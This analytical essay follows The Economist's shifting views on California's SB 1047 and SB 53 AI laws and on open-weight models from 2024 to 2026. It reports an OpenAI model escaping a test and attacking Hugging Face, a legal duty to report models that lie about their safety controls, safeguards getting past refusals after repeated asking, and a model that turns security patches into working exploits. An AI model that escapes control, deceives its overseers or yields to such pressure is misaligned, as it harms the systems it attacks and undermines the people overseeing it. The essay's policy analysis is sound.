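The Economist conceded that the protection for whistleblowers was sensible, that lawmakers should not ignore safety risks, and that specific safety rules might be needed in time. It said the focus on present harms was right "for now". Its position was therefore that such a law was premature, which is easier to defend than the language about religion.

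### Supporters and critics

A blogger who supported the bill complained that the leader had used the word "quasi-religious" in place of an argument. This is nearly right, although the leader's sentence about weapons materials does make an argument about just one of the bill's categories of harm.

A reader of the blog thought the leader contradicted the paper's own journalism, which had reported widespread concern among experts, and suspected that someone senior had changed their mind. A simpler explanation is that The Economist's reporting does not bind its leaders, and the schools brief took much the same line that month. Still, the leader did contradict the reporting. The AI experts in the forecasting tournament that the paper covered in 2023 still took the risk of catastrophe seriously after months of organised argument with sceptics. A leader-writer may think they are wrong, but their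 view does not seem much like a religious belief if they still held it after that much argument.

Yoshua Bengio, whom The Economist has cited as an authority on the danger, argued for the bill in a Fortune op-ed that Wiener's office helped to arrange. *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024) called it a light-touch first step that would turn promises companies had already made, including those in Seoul, into legal duties, so that careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage against careless ones. It added that society does not let makers of medicines or aircraft grade their own homework. SB 1047 only partly met that standard, because companies would still have written their own protocols and run their own tests, with an auditor checking them afterwards. A letter by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and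 stressed that it involved no licences.

On the other side, the leader cited Andrew Ng's warning that the bill would "paralyse" researchers unsure how to avoid breaking the law. The wording seems to come from *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (Ng, 2024), a letter written before the August amendments. Ng predicted paralysis for "many teams" of developers and objected to the threat of perjury charges, the powers of the Frontier Model Division, and its freedom to lower the threshold for fine-tuning. Wiener had removed all three by the time the leader appeared. Few academics could have spent $100m on training a model in any case, though many worried about losing access to the downloadable models they study.

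Ng still opposed the amended bill, calling it only "less bad". In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Ng argued that governments should regulate applications rather than the technology. Ng's example was an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. However, SB 1047 required reasonable care, not a guarantee. It also held companies responsible only where their model had materially helped cause the harm, and a motor contributes much less to a bomb than expert instructions would.

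Zoe Lofgren, a Californian congresswoman, raised a better objection, which the leader left out. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, in Communications of the ACM, summarises her argument that the science of AI safety was so young that neither the government nor the industry had finished working out how to test a model. A duty to take reasonable care is hard to follow when nobody has settled what such care requires. The bill's defenders could answer that courts have long applied that standard to new products, and that companies already owed this duty under ordinary negligence law. But if companies already owed it, the bill added less protection than its defenders sometimes implied.

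The companies' positions also undermine The Economist's 2023 suggestion that early leaders in AI favour strict rules because these hold back their rivals. OpenAI and Google, both early leaders, opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs, but only after obtaining many of the changes it wanted.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29th 2024, as The Economist had asked, but his veto message contradicted the leader on the main point. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and expressly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

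Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. The $83m start-up shows that this gap was real, but that is a reason to widen a law, and The Economist wanted no such law yet. Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Judging a system by its setting works well for medical software but badly for a model that could help someone design a weapon, because that person may be using it at home.

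Wiener replied that Newsom, in his veto message, had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. According to his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the governor's staff had offered none of this feedback while the bill could still be amended.

In practice, Newsom followed The Economist's priorities fairly closely. California enacted more than a dozen narrower AI laws that month, including one that makes companies disclose information about their training data and another that requires watermarks on AI-generated content (Friedland, 2024, *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047*).

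### SB 53

Newsom also appointed a group of experts to propose a better approach. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, who had both opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, found that the evidence of risks from weapons and from loss of control had grown since its draft that March. Wiener turned the recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It has been in force since January 2026.

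The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) mainly requires companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risk. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* states that the act creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500m of damage from cyberattacks or autonomous crimes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage |
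| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 still identifies frontier models by a training threshold of 10^26 operations, so in 2025 Newsom accepted a measure of size that had been the main objection in 2024. But a company now risks much less if its model exceeds the threshold. Developers with revenue below $500m have even lighter duties, according to a summary by the California State Assembly.

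The new law is stricter in one respect. A company must tell the state if it finds in testing that a model has lied about how well its safety controls work, and the lie materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. But late amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that do harm, which could leave near misses unreported. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI disclosed the case to European regulators, and cites doubts about whether American state laws are equipped for such events. SB 1047 would have counted an escape as a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

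### The paper changes its mind

By then The Economist had changed its view. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. In a leader of April 16th, *America wakes up to AI’s dangerous power* (2026), the paper judged that after Mythos a laissez-faire approach was "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise". It wanted international co-operation on safety, starting with China. In *The squabble between America’s government and Anthropic*, an article about the company's dispute with the Pentagon, the paper wrote that long-feared safety risks were "already becoming realities". It also disclosed that Anthropic sponsors its "Insider" shows. Anthropic has long argued for safety rules, but nothing suggests that the sponsorship influenced the paper's view.

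The Economist made its fullest statement in July 2026, in the leader *America should not imprison frontier AI*. It warned that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were extraordinarily good hackers and "could become capable advisers to bioterrorists". It said that AI had not yet caused a calamity but might, and that the Trump administration understandably wanted to regulate before one happened. In 2024 The Economist had told Newsom to veto SB 1047, which had the same purpose.

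The Economist now complained that the government seemed to be making up rules as it went along. In mid-June officials had put export controls on Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. The controls at first barred only foreigners from using it, but Anthropic decided that it could comply only by blocking everyone. The Commerce Department abruptly lifted the ban on June 30th, after Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards.

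The Economist proposed that elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate and then stand back. Technical bodies would evaluate each new model, and the developer would release it first to trusted institutions and later to everyone else. The proposal was modelled on finance and electric power, where industry bodies carry out much of the oversight under government supervision. The paper opposed withholding the best models permanently, because Chinese laboratories were only months behind and because a sudden release after years of delay would be more disruptive than a gradual one.

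This plan keeps much of The Economist's older outlook, including its distrust of politicians who micromanage companies and its wish to get useful technology to the public. But the plan is stricter than SB 1047 in one way, because it calls for a formal evaluation period before a model's general release. The bill would have let companies run their own tests and then release their models without waiting for approval.

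This is partly because AI's skill at hacking, which was mostly a forecast in August 2024, was a fact by the summer of 2026. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter published in 2026, acknowledged the danger even though it appeared in the newsletter of Ng, a prominent critic of the bill. The letter called the chance that attackers would exploit software flaws before defenders could fix them "a legitimate risk", and described companies' voluntary sharing of models with the government as reasonable.

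The evidence on biological weapons has changed less. By 2025 an OpenAI model had matched expert forecasts for a team of top virologists, but the July leader discussed only what models "could become". It did not explain why control over materials, The Economist's main argument in 2024, was no longer reassuring.

In fairness, The Economist said in 2024 that safety rules might eventually be needed. But laws take time to come into force. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its yearly audits would have begun in January 2026, about three months before Mythos appeared. Waiting until the danger was plain meant that the federal government had to improvise rules, which The Economist then criticised.

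## Open-weight models

Anthropic could withhold Mythos, and later adjust the safeguards on Fable, because it had never let anyone download either model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control. In the summer of 2024 The Economist ran guest essays for and against open models, and in November it published a leader supporting them.

### What a company gives away

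A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Developers produce the weights by running training code on a huge collection of text, the training data. Separate inference code then uses the weights to answer questions. Someone who has the weights and the inference code can run the model privately and train it further to change its behaviour. But without the training data and training code, they can't rebuild the model or check what it learned from.

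Meta called its Llama models open-source and published their weights, but it kept the data secret and restricted who could use the models. In August 2024 the Open Source Initiative, an industry body, issued a draft definition of open-source AI that Llama did not meet. The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community* compared Meta to a corporation that takes over a nudist beach and declares thongs the new nudity. Stefano Maffulli, the initiative's head, accused Zuckerberg of "bullying the industry". Meta replied that openness was a matter of degree, and that none of the few models meeting the definition was state of the art.

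The OSI announced its final definition on October 28th (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*), and critics then attacked it as too loose. It asked developers to describe their training data but let them keep the data secret. The security expert Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objected that the data are a neural network's real source code because they program it. One of Schneier's readers called a model that nobody else can retrain "just freeware".

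The Economist's *A battle is raging over the definition of open-source AI*, reprinted in The Straits Times (2024), explains why companies wanted the open-source label. Open-source code underlies Android, iOS and the four largest web browsers. Developers who share their code get help improving it, can prove it is trustworthy and sometimes earn money from support. Meta and others hoped to gather hobbyists and start-ups into a force that could rival the billion-dollar labs. The label also had legal value, because the EU's AI Act makes exceptions for open-source models. Maffulli suspected Meta of "abusing" the term to benefit from those exceptions.

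The quarrel matters less for safety than it seems, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs its weights and has little use for the data. "Open-weight" is therefore more useful than "open-source", the term The Economist mostly used.

### Three guest essays

At the end of July 2024 *The Economist* published a pair of By Invitation essays. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, and Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the one in favour of keeping the code behind AI open. Casado had already made the political case to the American Senate in Casado (2023), *Written Statement of Martin Casado*. He argued that "doomerism" is itself the danger, because people predict the end of humanity with little or no data, the public panics, and the resulting rules stifle useful inventions. He later complained in Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), *The State of American AI Policy*, that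 policymakers had wrongly equated open-source AI with nuclear risk.

Both entrepreneurs stood to gain from open models. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm of the accelerationist Marc Andreessen, and runs its $1.25bn infrastructure fund, according to 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025). Start-ups that build on other people's models do better when those models are cheap or free. Stoica co-founded Databricks, a data company that had released its own open model that spring.

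Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, took the other side, which was surprising because he founded Creative Commons, which promotes free sharing of creative work, and once sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation. He argued that the analogy between AI models and open-source software is too simple. Researchers may learn something from the weights of a very capable model, but he thought that benefit had to be weighed against the risk of misuse. Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) quotes his conclusion: "At some point, that risk is clearly too great." *Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig* (Pedro, 2024), a reader's summary, describes his practical proposal that developers should freely share the source code, training data and inference code but restrict the weights.

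That is nearly the reverse of what Meta did, since Meta gave away the weights and kept the data. It would let students and rivals learn how to build a model while leaving the cost of training as a barrier to misuse. But that barrier gets lower as computing gets cheaper.

Lessig was blunter in an interview with Transformer, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, comparing open weights to a free bomb that nobody can necessarily defuse. He argued that someone can believe in Linux, the open-source operating system, without believing in opening every risk to the world. But he thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to be very dangerous, and that poor countries might get AI only through open projects. He said better safeguards, such as kill switches built into chips or protections that users can't remove, might resolve his concern. Lessig had no evident commercial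 stake, but was representing a group of OpenAI whistleblowers.

The third essay, *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (Zuckerberg and Ek, 2024), appeared on August 21st. It argued that open-source models spread power beyond a few large companies, let developers build cheaply on the latest work and give institutions more control over their data. It said Europe should benefit because it has more open-source developers than America, but that its overlapping rules and inconsistent guidance were discouraging them. The two executives accepted rules against known harms and opposed "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms". The Economist took the same position in its leader on SB 1047 that month.

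Their evidence was mostly about Meta. Privacy regulators had told the company to delay training on Europeans' public Facebook posts. According to the essay, Meta had broken no law and the regulators simply could not agree. Meta would therefore not release its next Llama models, which could understand images, in Europe. Such uncertainty is a real problem, but the dispute was about whether a company may train on people's posts, and the same question would arise just as much for a closed model. Meta itself also chose to keep the new models out of Europe.

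Meta wanted European data and wanted developers to make Llama the standard. Spotify, Ek's company, uses AI to recommend music and would benefit from free models. Meta also sponsored a September 2024 report on open-source AI, which came from Economist Impact (2024), a sister business, and not from the newspaper.

### The November leader

*Why open-source AI models are good for the world* (The Economist, November 9th 2024) began by pointing out that companies now wanting to close off AI technology had themselves built on open research. Engineers at Google had published the transformer, the neural-network design that the T in GPT stands for. Google and Meta had also shared TensorFlow and PyTorch, the tools most developers use to build such networks.

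After news broke on November 1st that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama 2 for military purposes, The Economist answered the accusations by saying that many Chinese models were already about as good as Meta's, so Llama gave China little it lacked. The answer was sound, especially as Llama 2 was more than a year old. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, called Reuters' account of the affair "profoundly misleading" in Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph*.

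The other accusation was that terrorists and criminals could strip out the safeguards. Anthropic had warned that someone could train an open model on sensitive data and use it to make biological weapons. The Economist answered that the information needed for such a weapon was already online. It also repeated Zuckerberg's claim that well-designed open models should help defenders more than attackers, though he was an interested party and the claim needed evidence.

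In the leader, The Economist accepted that open models could be abused, like any technology, and that sensitive or cutting-edge work would still need closed ones. No open model from a big lab fully met the OSI's definition, and Llama's licence excluded applications with more than 700m monthly users. The Economist thought Meta would profit from opening up further. It asked governments to apply the same safety rules to open and closed models and to avoid intellectual-property restrictions that hinder research.

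Equal rules do not settle who pays when a free model does harm. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, takes up the phrase "good for the world" and argues that giving something away should not protect the giver from liability, just as charities no longer escape it. This approach would suit *The Economist*'s liberalism quite well because it needs no new regulator, but it would do little about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

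### A release that nobody can undo

The leader mentioned that users can remove safeguards, but it did not address the permanence of a release. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, ban a user, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these options are "lost permanently" once the weights are public. Developers can still train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. The institute's testers didn't need to do so when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, because it complied after they asked again a few times.

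The comparison with open-source software fails here. Publishing code makes software safer because strangers find the flaws and the developers release a fix, which most users want to install. But someone planning an attack has no reason to replace a dangerous model with a safer one.

Defenders of open models reply that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds to what is already available. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that closed models leak, that users get round their safeguards, and that closing everything lets a few firms decide what the rest may build. The Economist's two answers in 2024 also considered added risk, and both held that Llama added little to what the internet or Chinese labs already offered. There is good evidence that closed models offer less protection than their makers would like. *From cyber-security to biosecurity* (2026), a leader of May 7th, cites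 a study in which 90% of novices extracted answers about virology from models that should have refused.

The test is right in principle, but its result depends on what the new model is compared with. If each new open model is compared with the last one, every step may look small while the total becomes large. The result also changes when a developer withholds a model from the public altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because an equally capable open model would then give strangers an ability they could not have got by tricking a chatbot.

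Later evidence has weakened the claim about biological information the most. Textbooks alone don't teach people to work out why an experiment with a virus failed. *Bio hazards*, an Economist report from 2026, describes a test of this skill with 322 questions. Leading experts, who each took portions of the test, scored 22% on average, and novices using AI scored 28%. The latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. So the models offer something that an internet search does not, though the novices got only part of that benefit, and a written test doesn't show how well someone would do in a laboratory.

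The Economist reversed its position in its May leader. It wanted governments to limit access to any system that might enable bioterrorism until scientists find better safeguards, "especially" open-source models, because nobody can recall them or monitor their use. It said such models would never be safe in public hands, "like nuclear weapons", a comparison Lessig had made and Casado had rejected. It also gave up its main argument against SB 1047, which relied on control over materials, because ordinary laboratory technology may be enough to make a lethal virus. It acknowledged that public models still seemed to give novices little practical help with laboratory work.

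The evidence for Zuckerberg's claim about defenders is mixed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself when an OpenAI model attacked it in 2026. Its boss, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* counters that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports the critic. The newer GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacker benefited from public access to both the fixes and the model.

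### How far behind, and who leads

How much an open release adds depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a common index. On December 3rd 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score of 337 matched what Claude Fable 5.1 had achieved 93 days before. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4th, and it grows daily until another open model catches up.

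| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best open model (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6-7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4-7 months |

These figures probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public ones. Raschka also leaves out models that labs have not released. Still, a lag of months leaves little time. Less than five months after America imposed export controls on Fable, anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher overall than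 the June version of Fable. It may be worse at hacking, where open models lag further behind.

The Economist's premise that Chinese models were about as good as Meta's now looks too cautious. When Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, it was only 71 days behind the closed frontier. By December 2026 the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the Chinese leader, so keeping American weights secret would now deny China very little. In November 2024 Meta's Nick Clegg had warned that China's open models might become the world's standard if America faltered (Fortune, 2024). The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes soaring demand for such models.

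The hope that openness would stop a few Californian companies from holding all the power has also partly come true, since their products have strong free alternatives. These are also cheap to run. A long simulated cyber-attack cost the British testers about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's. But Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) warned in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that talk of openness often distracts from how concentrated the industry is. The best open models come from well-funded companies, which can stop publishing them at any time.

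China's lead makes The Economist's newer position harder to carry out. GLM-5.2 comes from Zhipu, which promised in Seoul not to release models if it could not keep their severe risks within limits. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber-attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. The Economist wanted limits on dangerous open models in May 2026, and in July it called a ban on Chinese ones unworkable. If both judgments are right, the limits depend on Chinese laboratories agreeing to withhold their most dangerous weights.

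Without such an agreement, the main protection is the lag between closed and open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it at about six months and argues that, if closed models are safe, they can use that time to warn people and prepare defences. That is long enough to fix much software, but the May leader doubted that defenders have a similar advantage in biology.
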